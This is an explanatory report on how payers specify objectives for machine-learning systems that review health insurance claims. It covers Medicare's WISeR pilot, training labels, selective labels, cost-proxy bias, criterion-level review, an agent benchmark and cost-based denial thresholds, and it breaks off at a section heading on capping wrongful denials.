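# Specifying objectives for machine-learning systems that review insurance claims and coverage requests

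## How claims and coverage requests are reviewed

Health insurers and public health programmes pay only for care that meets written conditions, called coverage criteria, and employ reviewers to check requests and bills against them. For most treatments the criteria include medical necessity, which US Medicare law describes as care that is "reasonable and necessary". Reviewers can make a wrongful denial, which refuses a service that met the criteria, or a wrongful payment, which covers one that did not. Payers now give parts of this work to machine-learning systems, which find patterns in past records instead of following rules written by a programmer. Someone has to decide what such a system should achieve, which is called its objective. The objective is harder to state than it looks because a payer that means to pay for what is covered often also saves money when it refuses to pay.

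Most of the public evidence comes from the United States. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. In January 2026 it began a six-state pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). In the pilot, private technology firms review 13 kinds of service under traditional Medicare, the part of the programme that pays doctors and hospitals directly. CMS publishes its manuals for the pilot, so outsiders can trace a request from start to finish.

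### One request, from submission to appeal

A surgeon might propose a spinal cord stimulator for a patient with chronic back pain. This implanted device sends electrical pulses to the spinal cord to dull pain. The surgeon's office follows CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2025) and sends the request to the firm that covers its state, or to the regional Medicare contractor, which normally forwards it within a day. The office includes the medical records and the codes for the procedure and diagnosis.

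At intake, the firm follows CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025) and checks whether the service is on the pilot's list, the surgeon practises in the right state, and the patient's Medicare number is valid. If a request fails any of these checks, the firm returns it as a "dismissal" without considering whether the patient needs the device.

The firm then compares the records with the coverage criteria. For a stimulator that the surgeon places by laminectomy (removing part of a vertebra), CMS wants documentation of:

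- the painful condition and a physical examination
- at least one other treatment, such as drugs, injections or physical therapy, that failed or was unsuitable, since stimulation should be a late resort
- an evaluation by a team with psychological, surgical, medical and physical-therapy members
- a trial with a temporary electrode that brought 50% relief and better function
- a reason why the patient cannot have leads that go in through the skin, a procedure that Medicare reviews under a separate programme.

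These look like conditions a machine could check, and CMS's *WISeR Prior Authorization Reason Codes and Statements* (2026) turns them into six numbered reasons for refusal. The manual's phrase "50% reduction in pain relief" literally describes a trial that went badly, and the matching refusal code mentions pain relief with no percentage. The manual's last condition is that a patient must be unsuitable for leads through the skin, but code WM025 makes a contraindication to such leads a ground for refusal, which seems to be the wrong way round. Both problems arise before any model is trained. An experienced nurse would probably see past them, but software that applies the text literally might not.

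The firm normally has three days to decide, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient. An approval is valid for 120 days and makes payment likely but not certain. CMS calls a refusal a "non-affirmation". A clinician with relevant expertise must review it before the firm sends it, a requirement CMS applies only to refusals. The letter must explain what was missing. Firms may also refuse a request because it contains technical errors, so a non-affirmation in the data can mean that the patient did not qualify for the device or that the request was missing a page. The reason codes do little to distinguish these cases, because most of the codes for stimulators cite insufficient documentation for both.

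After a refusal, the surgeon can resubmit as often as necessary, with more records, and can ask for a "peer-to-peer" conversation with a clinician who knows the specialty. The surgeon cannot appeal yet, because Medicare does not count a refusal at this stage, called a non-affirmation, as a payment decision. The surgeon would first have to implant the device and bill for it. Medicare would certainly deny the claim, and the surgeon could then appeal to the regional contractor. Medicare would also refuse the associated bills for anaesthesia, the facility and the device. Before operating, the surgeon's office should warn the patient in writing that Medicare will probably not pay. An appeal is therefore possible only if someone is willing to finance the operation first.

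### Review before, during and after care

The surgeon in this example sought prior authorization, which is review of a request before the service. WISeR makes prior authorization optional, but a surgeon who operates first and then bills faces pre-payment review instead. The regional contractor suspends the claim, and the firm asks for the records. If the surgeon's office does not respond within 45 days, the claim is denied.

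Post-payment audit comes later still, after the payer has settled the claim. A reviewer pulls the records behind the claim, and the payer takes the money back if they don't support it. WISeR firms use a version of this for providers they have exempted from prior authorization. The firms may request up to ten sets of records a year, and the regional contractor recovers payment for any service that proves unnecessary.

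Concurrent review takes place while a patient is staying in a hospital, rehabilitation unit or nursing facility. The payer approves some days, asks for an update and decides whether to pay for more. WISeR doesn't use concurrent review because it covers outpatient and home settings, but the process is important in private plans. The timing of a review affects who bears the risk of a wrongful denial. Before surgery, a wrongful denial delays the patient's treatment and may prevent it. During a stay, it forces a sick person to choose between leaving and paying. After the care is over, the provider usually bears the loss, unless the patient agreed to pay.

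### Who gains from a denial

*Institutional* incentives differ more between payers than the common word "insurer" suggests. A rough expression helps to compare them. Let *C* be the cost of the service, *s* the share of any unpaid amount that the reviewing organisation keeps, *q* the probability that someone later reverses the denial, and *a* the cost of handling the dispute. The organisation's expected gain from a denial is then

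*s*(1 − *q*)*C* − *a*.

For the regional contractors of traditional Medicare, *s* is zero. These private insurers process claims for a territory, and CMS pays them for what their reviews cost, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Notice* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. A denial saves public money but earns the contractor nothing extra. Contractors also review few claims by hand. GAO cited its own 2016 finding that staff manually reviewed less than one percent. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports that prior authorization has covered only a short list of services, including some implanted spinal stimulators and recurring ambulance rides. This arrangement leaves more room for wrongful payments than for wrongful denials. WISeR changes *s* because CMS pays the technology firms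 a share of averted spending, the amount it estimates their denials saved Medicare.

Medicare Advantage plans are near the other end. These private plans receive a fixed monthly payment for each member, adjusted for the member's health, and must provide Medicare's benefits out of it. A plan keeps whatever it does not spend on a stimulator, so *s* is close to one. The gain from spending less is limited because federal rules require plans to spend at least 85% of their revenue on care and quality improvement, dissatisfied members can leave, and a patient who goes without one treatment may need a more expensive one next year at the same plan's expense. Insurers that sell ordinary policies are in much the same position, with premiums in place of the government's payment. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) notes more generally that each upheld denial saves a payer the cost of an expensive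 service, and describes an "automation arms race" in which payers automate cost control and providers automate their replies.

Many large US employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. A denial then saves the employer money, and the insurer earns its administrative fee either way. This would make *s* zero again, but some administrators also charge a percentage of what their review programmes save. Even without such a fee, an administrator wants to keep the client, and clients watch both their costs and their employees' complaints.

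The expression leaves out lawsuits, regulators and reviewers' professional conscience. None of its terms represents whether the patient met the criteria. Correctness enters only through *q*, on the assumption that wrongful denials are reversed more often than justified ones. If hardly anyone contests a denial, *q* is low for both kinds, and a payer looking only at its accounts would have trouble telling them apart.

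### What the software does

The oldest review software applies fixed rules. For example, a rule might stop any claim that has a certain procedure code but no diagnosis from an approved list. Rules work well for intake, and people can inspect them because a person wrote each one.

A classifier instead learns from past cases. It takes in codes, age, earlier treatments and perhaps the provider's history, and produces a score, such as the probability that a request meets the criteria. Staff then decide what should happen at each score. Length-of-stay predictors are used for review during a stay. They compare a patient with earlier patients and estimate how many days of care this one will need. The best-known example is nH Predict, the tool at the centre of a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. It forecasts the length of stay, but coverage depends on whether the patient still needs skilled care, and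 a patient who recovers more slowly than average may still need it after the predicted stay ends.

Language models work on free text. In the stimulator case, a model might search a few hundred pages of records for the psychological evaluation and the trial electrode results, then put each passage next to the criterion it concerns.

State regulators have produced the fullest count of such tools. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, reports the answers of 93 health insurers to a survey that 16 states ran between October 2024 and January 2025. Of the 93 insurers, 84% used AI or machine learning somewhere in their business. The 76 insurers that answered about policies that individuals buy gave the following answers.

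| Purpose | Use, plan or explore | Already in production |
|---|---|---|
| Review prior authorizations for approval | 52 (68%) | 29 |
| Decide whether a service needs prior authorization | 26 (34%) | 7 |
| Determine eligibility for benefits | 20 (26%) | 10 |
| Review prior authorizations for denial | 9 (12%) | 4 |

The counts are rough. The *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the regulators' joint body, puts prior authorization tools at 29% "in production", compared with 62% for claims adjudication and 70% for utilization management, the broader process of checking whether care is necessary. Those percentages leave out insurers with no plans in the area concerned, so the 29% works out to 18 companies, which is hard to reconcile with the 29 in the table. The survey also excluded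 fixed-rule scorecards and the plans that employers fund themselves, and it is nearly two years old. Michael Humphreys, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, acknowledged in InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* that the delay was already skewing the numbers when regulators first presented them. Use today is very likely higher than the survey shows.

Insurers' comments help explain the gap between approval and denial. One told DeFrain and colleagues that its model could approve a request or pass it to a human, but "NOT" deny it. Others described software that extracts passages from scanned records for a clinician to check. Human review is a real safeguard, but the model is still part of the denial process. It determines which patients are approved instantly and which wait for a person, who may know that the software did not approve the request. The cases that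 reach people also tend to be the difficult ones, because AI mostly automates the simplest and least costly authorizations, according to Healthcare Economist (2026), an economics blog. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* reports that many insurers do not document the accuracy of their models, so outsiders largely cannot tell how accurately requests are sorted.

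There is some public evidence on whether language models could do the whole job. In *χ-Bench*, Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of health-administration software and gave AI agents 75 long tasks with a handbook of 1,290 documents. In the payer tasks, an agent had to take in a request, check the plan's policy, carry the case through nurse and physician review, and issue a determination. The best agent overall, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, completed 28.0% of all tasks and 41.3% of the payer tasks. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures are best read as a lower bound on what current models can do. The test was also demanding, since one wrong step could fail a case. Finding a psychological evaluation in a file is much easier and closer to what insurers said they were doing.

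### Where the objective is set

CMS states two aims for WISeR in one paragraph of its provider manual. The first is to bring services into line with existing coverage criteria. The second comes from the mandate of its innovation centre, which is to test ways to reduce spending while maintaining or improving quality. The aims are compatible as long as the only spending cut is for care that did not meet the criteria. To act on either aim, people have to turn it into something a model can learn or a contractor can invoice for, and they do this in four places.

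The training label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. For stimulator requests, it could be the original reviewer's decision or the verdict of specialists who reread the file. Using the original decisions requires no new reviews, but it carries over the original reviewers' mistakes. Michelle Mello, a Stanford researcher who studies these systems, warned in KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* that AI could "replicate a bad human system" if it trains on that system's data.

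A threshold is the score at which a system moves from one decision to another. WISeR uses one to exempt providers from review, where the score is the share of a provider's requests that the firm approved. CMS set the threshold at 90%, across at least ten requests, and allows firms to lower it but not raise it. The firm for Washington state chose 80%, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026). This exempted more providers from review without changing any model.

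An outside reviewer's contract payment may cover the cost of the work, as it does for the regional contractors, or be a share of averted spending, as in WISeR. A staff target is the measure a supervisor uses to judge an employee, which might be the number of files closed per day or how closely the employee's decisions follow the software.

Different people usually control these settings, and they may never meet. Data scientists choose the label, an operations manager adjusts the threshold, lawyers and procurement officers write the contract, and a supervisor sets the staff's targets. A payer can therefore train a model on carefully checked labels and still cause wrongful denials that nobody asked for, because it judges its nurses on savings.

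All four settings tend to rely on proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the real goal, mostly because they are cheaper to measure. To learn whether a denial was right, a payer has to pay a qualified clinician to read the whole file again, but it can get savings and denial rates directly from the claims system. A proxy can work well until someone's pay or promotion depends on it. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this problem in British monetary policy in 1975, and Goodhart's law is usually summarized as saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

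Suppose a payer finds that its most careful reviewers deny 12% of stimulator requests and its careless ones deny 5%, and sets 12% as everyone's target. The careless reviewers can reach 12% by refusing files that lack a page, without reading any more closely. Denials then rise, wrongful payments barely change, and the payer can no longer use the denial rate to identify its careful reviewers.

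## Choosing what the model is trained to predict

The training label determines what a model's score means. Suppose a payer trains a classifier on old files marked "denied" or "approved". A score of 0.8 then means that reviewers denied about 80% of similar files. If specialists instead mark each file by whether it met the coverage criteria, a score of 0.8 from an otherwise identical model can mean that about 80% of similar files did not meet them.

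A classifier estimates P(*L* = 1 | *x*), the probability that a file with contents *x* carries the label *L*. A coverage decision depends on *M*, which is 1 if the service met the criteria. More training data improves the estimate of *L* but does not make *L* match *M* in the files where they differ. Payers can choose from at least five candidates for *L*.

| Training label | What the model learns | Errors it inherits | Goal it fits |
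|---|---|---|---|
| Past reviewers' decisions | How reviewers tend to decide | Shared misreadings of the policy, refusals over missing pages | Forecasting decisions and workload |
| Decisions after appeal | How cases end once some people have contested a denial | The same, except where someone appealed and won | Forecasting final payments |
| Future cost or use of care | How much a patient will spend or use | Past barriers to care and past limits on payment | Budgeting |
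| Fraud findings | Which claims resemble those where investigators found fraud | Uneven scrutiny, undetected fraud | Choosing what to investigate |
| Whether each criterion is met | How a specialist would read the file against the policy | Specialists' mistakes, flaws in the policy, incomplete files | Paying for what is covered |

All five have legitimate uses, but problems arise when a payer builds a model for one goal and then uses it for another. Payers are tempted to do this because their databases already contain the labels in the first four rows.

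### Past decisions and appeals

*Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (Campos, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns from past decisions. The data were 99,079 synthetic claims, of which 27.4% counted as denied because their final status was "rejected" or "partially paid". On claims the model had not seen, its AUC was 0.90, so it would score a randomly chosen denied claim above a randomly chosen paid one 90% of the time. Past decisions are the right label for this tool because it is meant for claims analysts and billing teams who want to know what a payer will do before they submit a claim.

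Whether a claim was denied would be a poor label for the payer's own use. The software of Campos and colleagues recalculates a claim's risk of denial under changes that billing staff might make, such as obtaining an approved pre-authorization or getting the claim processed in a typical time. Processing time may help to predict a denial, but it has no bearing on whether the patient needed the service. A payer that decided claims with such a model could deny some of them because they took too long to process.

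Suppose a payer's policy on spinal cord stimulators accepts psychological evaluations by video, but most of its reviewers mistakenly believe the evaluation must take place in person. The payer trains a model on 1,000 of their decisions and has it deny any request whose predicted chance of denial is at least 50%.

| Type of request | Number | Met the criteria? | Past reviewers denied | Model denies |
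|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete file, evaluation in person | 600 | Yes | 30 (5%) | 0 |
| Complete file, evaluation by video | 100 | Yes | 80 (80%) | 100 |
| Trial electrode gave too little relief | 300 | No | 270 (90%) | 300 |

The reviewers made 140 mistakes, of which 110 were wrongful denials and 30 were wrongful approvals. On the same mix of requests, the model would make only 100, because training averaged out the reviewers' occasional slips. But the model has also turned a common misconception into a rule, so it would wrongly deny the 20 video patients whose requests well-informed reviewers used to approve.

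Testing the model against past decisions would largely hide this. The model agrees with the reviewers on 920 of the 1,000 files, including 80 video cases that both got wrong. The test would also count the model as wrong on 60 files where it was right and the reviewer had made a mistake.

Training on the decision after appeal corrects some of the wrong labels. Suppose 10 of the 80 wrongly denied video patients appeal, all of them win, and the payer changes their labels to "approved". The denial rate for video files drops to 70%, and the model still denies every video file. More than 30 of the 80 would have to win before the rate fell below half. People who appeal are also unlikely to be representative of everyone with a good case. Appeals can correct wrongful denials but not wrongful approvals, since nobody appeals an approval.

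### Cost as a stand-in for need

Payers also know what every patient has cost them. Cost can be a misleading measure of need, even though sicker people use more care on average. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 paper in *Science* by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, showed this for commercial software that health systems and payers use to pick patients for care management, which offers extra help from nurses and additional primary-care appointments. The software ranked patients by a score derived from insurance claims, much as a coverage model might, though it did not decide coverage.

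The researchers worked with a large academic hospital to link the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients to their medical records and costs. The software used one year of claims, excluding race, to predict total medical spending in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For other patients above the 55th, their own doctors considered whether to enrol them.

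At the 97th percentile of the software's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Yet the software predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, low trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

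The researchers then trained three models of their own that differed only in the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The chronic-conditions model was less able to find expensive patients. Its highest-scoring group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

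They also simulated filling the programme's places with the patients of highest predicted cost, which made 17.2% of those enrolled Black, compared with 29.2% when they selected by predicted chronic conditions. The actual share was 19.2%, so doctors' discretion on top of the score made much less difference than a new label would have.

The bigger change often cited in news coverage, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a thought experiment. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This used patients' actual health, which a real model has to predict, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of the disparity than as a forecast of what relabelling would achieve.

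The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess to 7,758, an 84% reduction, with the rest of the model unchanged. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the manufacturer, Optum (part of UnitedHealth Group), thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the software or provide evidence against the study, according to another report in the database.

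Later work has examined how to catch such a label in advance. Standard checks would probably not have helped. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity test would have approved cost, because it is a reliable and well-measured record of how much care people use. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* recommends that the developer and the buyer compare the proxy with clinical records, group by group, before deployment. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that its measure could identify the least biased of the same three labels using only 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available.

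Illness may not be the best label for care management either. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, point out that a comatose patient on a ventilator has high expected costs but can gain little from a care coordinator. They followed 9,266 adults in Washington State on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. Some clinics kept ranking patients by their risk of emergency visits and hospital stays, while others began ranking them by how much care management was likely to reduce that risk. The clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer such visits per 1,000 member-months than the others, after adjustment for earlier trends. The effect is large, but the researchers did not assign clinics at random, and several of them work for Waymark, the company that runs the care management programme.

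Risk, illness and expected benefit are all reasonable ways to allocate a scarce service. Coverage is different because a patient who meets the criteria is entitled to payment even if many others are sicker. Spending has another flaw here because it partly results from the payer's own decisions. If a payer denies a stimulator, the patient's recorded spending is low. Length-of-stay forecasts have the same problem because they are trained on recorded days of care. If payers used to end nursing-home stays too early, the recorded stays are shorter than those patients needed.

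### Cases with no recorded answer

A payer knows what each patient cost but seldom knows whether it was right to deny a request or pay a claim. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases that person, and judges do not release people at random.

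A model that learns from the released defendants can still produce a score for everyone, but the score means something narrower than its users think. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that users want to know how likely an outcome is for a given person, while the model estimates how likely it is for a person whom a human had already singled out as likely to have it.

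In coverage review, information is missing after both denials and payments. After a denial, the patient often goes without the service, and no one rereads the file unless someone appeals. Payments usually don't get a second look either. In traditional Medicare, contractors review few claims by hand, so nearly every claim lacks a human judgment on whether it should have been paid. A payer that treats every uncontested denial as correct and every unexamined payment as proper fills these gaps with guesses that favour its existing practice.

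Some methods try to correct for the gaps by using differences between decision-makers. If a lenient reviewer approves the kind of request that a strict one denies, the lenient reviewer's cases provide some evidence about the strict reviewer's. This doesn't work when reviewers agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* notes that standard corrections assume every type of case has some chance of receiving a label, which is untrue if experts always decide certain cases the same way. Payers train their reviewers to be consistent, and a misconception that all reviewers share is the hardest kind to find in the data.

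Missing labels are easier to recover for coverage decisions than for bail decisions. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, but a clinician can still read a denied request and judge whether it met the criteria, although this review is expensive. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which classifies the ways labels go wrong in decision software, accordingly places labels from human annotators among those that earlier decisions do not affect. For this to hold in practice, the payer would have to draw files from approved, denied and never-reviewed cases and hide the original decision from the annotators.

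Determining whether the patient would have been better off with the service is harder, because the answer depends partly on a course of treatment that never happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses this problem in forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have a recovery outcome to record. It applies the usual accuracy measures to cases where the outcome is certain. For the rest, experts estimate what would have happened, and the evaluation treats their estimates as informed guesses. A payer could similarly use reread files to test coverage decisions and keep any estimate of medical benefit separate.

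Fraud findings are selective in a similar way. Investigators confirm deliberate deception, such as billing for a visit that never took place, only where they look. Suppose two clinics each submit 1,000 bills, including 20 fraudulent ones, and the payer audits half of the first clinic's bills and 5% of the second's. If the audits catch every fraudulent bill they examine, they will find about ten at the first clinic and one at the second. A model trained on these findings would rate the first clinic ten times as risky. If the payer then concentrates its audits on the clinics the model rates as riskiest, the next round of data will seem to confirm the rating. Obermeyer and colleagues mention the same difficulty in policing, where software predicts measured crime, so its predictions also reflect the closer scrutiny that some groups receive.

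Random audits would help correct this, and a model built on them could help choose what to investigate. It would still be the wrong basis for a denial, because most wrongful payments probably involve no deception, and a clinic with a bad record also has patients who meet the criteria.

### Reviewing one criterion at a time

The remaining label records whether each written condition in the policy is met, rather than a single yes or no. The system judges each condition separately and combines the results by a fixed rule. Language models have made this more practical because they can apply a written condition to clinical notes without first learning from thousands of old claims. A payer then needs labelled files mainly to test the system.

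Policies combine conditions in two basic ways. An "all of" rule requires every item, while an "any of" rule requires at least one. The stimulator policy from Medicare's pilot uses both. The patient must meet all of its main conditions, but any one failed or unsuitable treatment satisfies the condition about earlier treatment.

Each item also needs three possible values: met, unmet and not shown. "Unmet" means that the file contains evidence against the condition, and "not shown" means that it contains no adequate evidence either way. The values combine as follows:

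- **All of:** unmet if any item is unmet; otherwise not shown if any item is not shown; otherwise met.
- **Any of:** met if any item is met; otherwise not shown if any item is not shown; otherwise unmet.

Three invented patients show the effect.

| Condition | Rule for its parts | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painful condition and physical examination | All of | Met | Met | Met |
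| Drugs, injections, physical therapy or another treatment failed or was unsuitable | Any of | Met: drugs failed, file silent on the rest | Met | Met |
| Psychological, surgical, medical and physical-therapy evaluation | All of | Met | Not shown: no psychological report | Not shown: no psychological report |
| Trial electrode brought 50% relief and better function | All of | Met | Met | Unmet: 30% relief |
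| Leads through the skin unsuitable | Single item | Met | Met | Met |
| **Whole policy** | **All of** | **Met: approve** | **Not shown: ask for the report** | **Unmet: send to a clinician** |

Patients B and C lack the same document. The report would settle B's case but would not change C's, because the trial electrode has already failed. A model trained on past refusals would be given two denied files, each missing the report, and might well learn to treat the missing report as the deciding factor. The three values also limit the harm when software overlooks a passage. If it misses B's report in a 300-page record, the surgeon's office receives an unnecessary question instead of a denial. The choice of threshold determines how much delay to accept to avoid a wrongful denial.

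Chen and colleagues, whose χ-Bench simulates the work of both providers and payers, distinguish documents that are sufficient, present but inadequate, or absent. In one of their provider tasks, a 67-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer needs a whole-body scan to see how far the cancer has spread. The scan requires four kinds of document. The clinic left his existing pathology report out of the request, and the specialist never wrote the required statement of how the scan would affect his treatment. Neither gap is evidence that he does not need the scan. The clinic can attach the report at once, but only the specialist can supply the statement.

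Software on the provider's side can create such gaps. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) had three language models each write 45 request letters for invented patients. All three models averaged above 97% of the maximum score on a mainly clinical scale, but their letters often lacked billing codes or a requested length of authorization, which payers need to process a request. The prompt had not specifically asked for these items, so the gap may be easy to close. Until it is closed, a persuasive letter about a patient who qualifies could still be recorded in the payer's data as a refusal.

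χ-Bench is also one of the few public tests of criterion-by-criterion review. It has 25 payer tasks, which start at various points between intake and a call with the patient's doctor. The right outcome is approval in nine of them, denial in ten, a request for more information in five, and in one a finding that the policy does not require coverage review. On average a task involves 9.2 criteria, and the longest has 50. For each criterion the task specifies the policy's wording, the section to cite and the facts in the chart that bear on it, together with an "all items" or "any item" rule. In one task a man of 52 with 18 months of snoring and daytime sleepiness needs an overnight sleep study. The agent has to check nine criteria, among them a score of at least 10 on a sleepiness questionnaire, on which he scored 14.

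Chen and colleagues grade every attempt in two layers. Ordinary code checks the case's final status, routing, recorded verdicts and required letters, and whether the agent altered any other patient's file. A language model then judges whether the reasoning follows from the chart and cites the right section of the policy. An attempt must pass both layers, so an agent that reaches the right decision but documents its reasoning badly fails.

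Claude Opus 4.6 had the best payer score, 41.3% over three attempts at each task. It passed ten tasks every time, one task once and the other 14 never. GPT-5.5 passed 32.0% of attempts and was less consistent, solving 12 tasks at least once but only three on all three attempts. This inconsistency is itself a problem for a payer, since two patients with identical files could receive different answers. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model than Opus 4.6, passed only 17.3%.

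These percentages do not measure accuracy on a single criterion. If errors were independent and nothing else could go wrong, an agent that judged 91% of criteria correctly would get all 9.2 right in about 42% of cases. Many failures also had other causes. Across the whole benchmark, including the provider and care-management tasks, 23.3% of failed attempts never took a required final step. Another 35.4% involved faulty clinical or procedural reasoning, often with the relevant evidence in view, and 13.2% mostly came from misreading the text of a criterion. On the payer tasks, removing the operating instructions from the handbook lowered GPT-5.5's score from 32.0% to 17.3%, while removing the medical library made little difference.

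The grading also introduces some uncertainty. A healthcare worker who checked nine attempts agreed with the grading model on 66 of 69 individual judgements. But the best agent's score across all three kinds of task fell from 28.0% to 21.8% when a different language model regraded its attempts.

The benchmark is also tidier than real work. Chen and colleagues kept a task only if every expected action could be traced to a section of the policy, and their reviewers settled disagreements by majority vote. Actual policies contain mistakes, like the stimulator manual's muddled phrase about pain relief, and terms such as "reasonable and necessary" on which qualified clinicians differ. When specialists disagree about whether a file meets a criterion and a majority vote settles it, the resulting label doesn't show that the case was close. A payer that keeps the differing readings can at least send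 similar files to a person.

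## Setting the threshold between approval and denial

Suppose a payer has trained a model on carefully checked labels, and the model can estimate *p*, the probability that a request meets the coverage criteria. The payer still has to choose a threshold, the value of *p* below which it denies the request. A threshold of one half treats a wrongful denial and a wrongful payment as equally bad, which they rarely are.

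### Deriving the threshold from the cost of each mistake

Let *C_D* be the cost of a wrongful denial and *C_P* the cost of a wrongful payment, and count correct decisions as free. A denial is wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × *C_D*. An approval is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C_P*. Denying costs less on average when *p* × *C_D* < (1 − *p*) × *C_P*, which rearranges to

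*p* < *C_P* / (*C_P* + *C_D*).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general theory for machine learning of decisions in which some errors are worse than others. Medical statisticians also use a person's threshold to infer how much worse that person considers one error than another. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Anyone who knows a payer's threshold can similarly work out the relative weight the payer implicitly gives to wrongful approvals and wrongful denials, even if nobody at the company wrote it down.

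Suppose a wrongful payment costs $10,000. If a wrongful denial costs $40,000, counting the harm to the patient, the threshold is 10,000/50,000, or 0.20. If the payer counts only the $500 it spends handling an appeal, the threshold is 10,000/10,500, or about 0.95. A request that is 90% likely to meet the criteria would be approved under the first threshold and denied under the second.

| | Counting harm to the patient | Counting only appeal costs |
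|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrongful denial | $40,000 | $500 |
| Threshold | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Expected cost of denying when *p* = 0.9 | $36,000 | $450 |
| Expected cost of approving when *p* = 0.9 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cheaper decision | Approve | Deny |

Both columns use the same model, and in either case the payer could truthfully say that it minimizes the expected cost of errors.

Even $500 may overstate what a wrongful denial costs the payer, because most patients never appeal. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health policy research organization KFF, reports that patients and providers appealed 11.5% of denials that year. If they appeal wrongful denials at the same rate, a $500 appeal adds less than $60 to the average cost of a wrongful denial, and the threshold rises above 0.99. The payments at stake can also be much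 larger than $10,000. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage insurers deny prior authorization requests for post acute care*, traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a skilled nursing facility stay in 2023 and $43,000 for a long-term acute care hospital stay.

The $500 calculation treats payment for covered care as money the payer owes. If a payer instead counts an unpaid bill as a gain, *C_D* becomes negative and denial costs less than approval at every value of *p*. The formula can't correct for this, so the payer has to decide which costs to count before anyone tunes a model.

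Harm to the patient is also hard to quantify. Delaying a scan may make no difference to one patient and kill another, and people will disagree about the dollar value of either outcome. A threshold of 0.20 is open to an objection of principle, because the payer would still refuse some patients who meet the criteria and are therefore entitled to payment. The payer can partly address this by asking for more records or having a clinician review the case, since a low *p* often reflects an incomplete file more than an ineligible patient.

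### Why a denial rate is not a substitute

A manager who tunes a model until it denies a target share of requests still needs the cost estimates. Suppose 150 of 1,000 requests fail the criteria, and two models each deny 150.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 150 | 150 |
| Correct denials | 140 | 50 |
| Wrongful denials | 10 | 100 |
| Wrongful payments | 10 | 100 |
| Cost of errors, at $40,000 and $10,000 each | $500,000 | $5 million |

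Both models deny 15% of requests, but model B's errors cost ten times as much. A quota can also cause errors when the model judges every request correctly. Suppose doctors learn the policy and only 50 of the next 1,000 requests fail the criteria. A 15% quota then requires at least 100 wrongful denials. If 300 requests fail, a payer that stops at 15% makes at least 150 wrongful payments. A threshold on *p* lets the number of denials rise and fall with the number of requests that fail the criteria.

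Published denial rates are hard to interpret for similar reasons. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025, with rates ranging from 5% at Elevance to 17% at UnitedHealth Group. But an insurer can have a low rate because it requires authorization for many services that it nearly always approves. An insurer that exempts its most reliable providers, as WISeR does, can have a high rate because only requests from the other providers are counted.

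The number of requests per member also matters. ACOI's *Call to Action* (2026), from an association of osteopathic internists, cites KFF's figures for 2024. Elevance received 3.0 requests per member and denied 4.2% of them, while UnitedHealth received 1.0 per member and denied 12.8%. Both insurers therefore denied about 13 requests per 100 members.

### Capping wrongful denials

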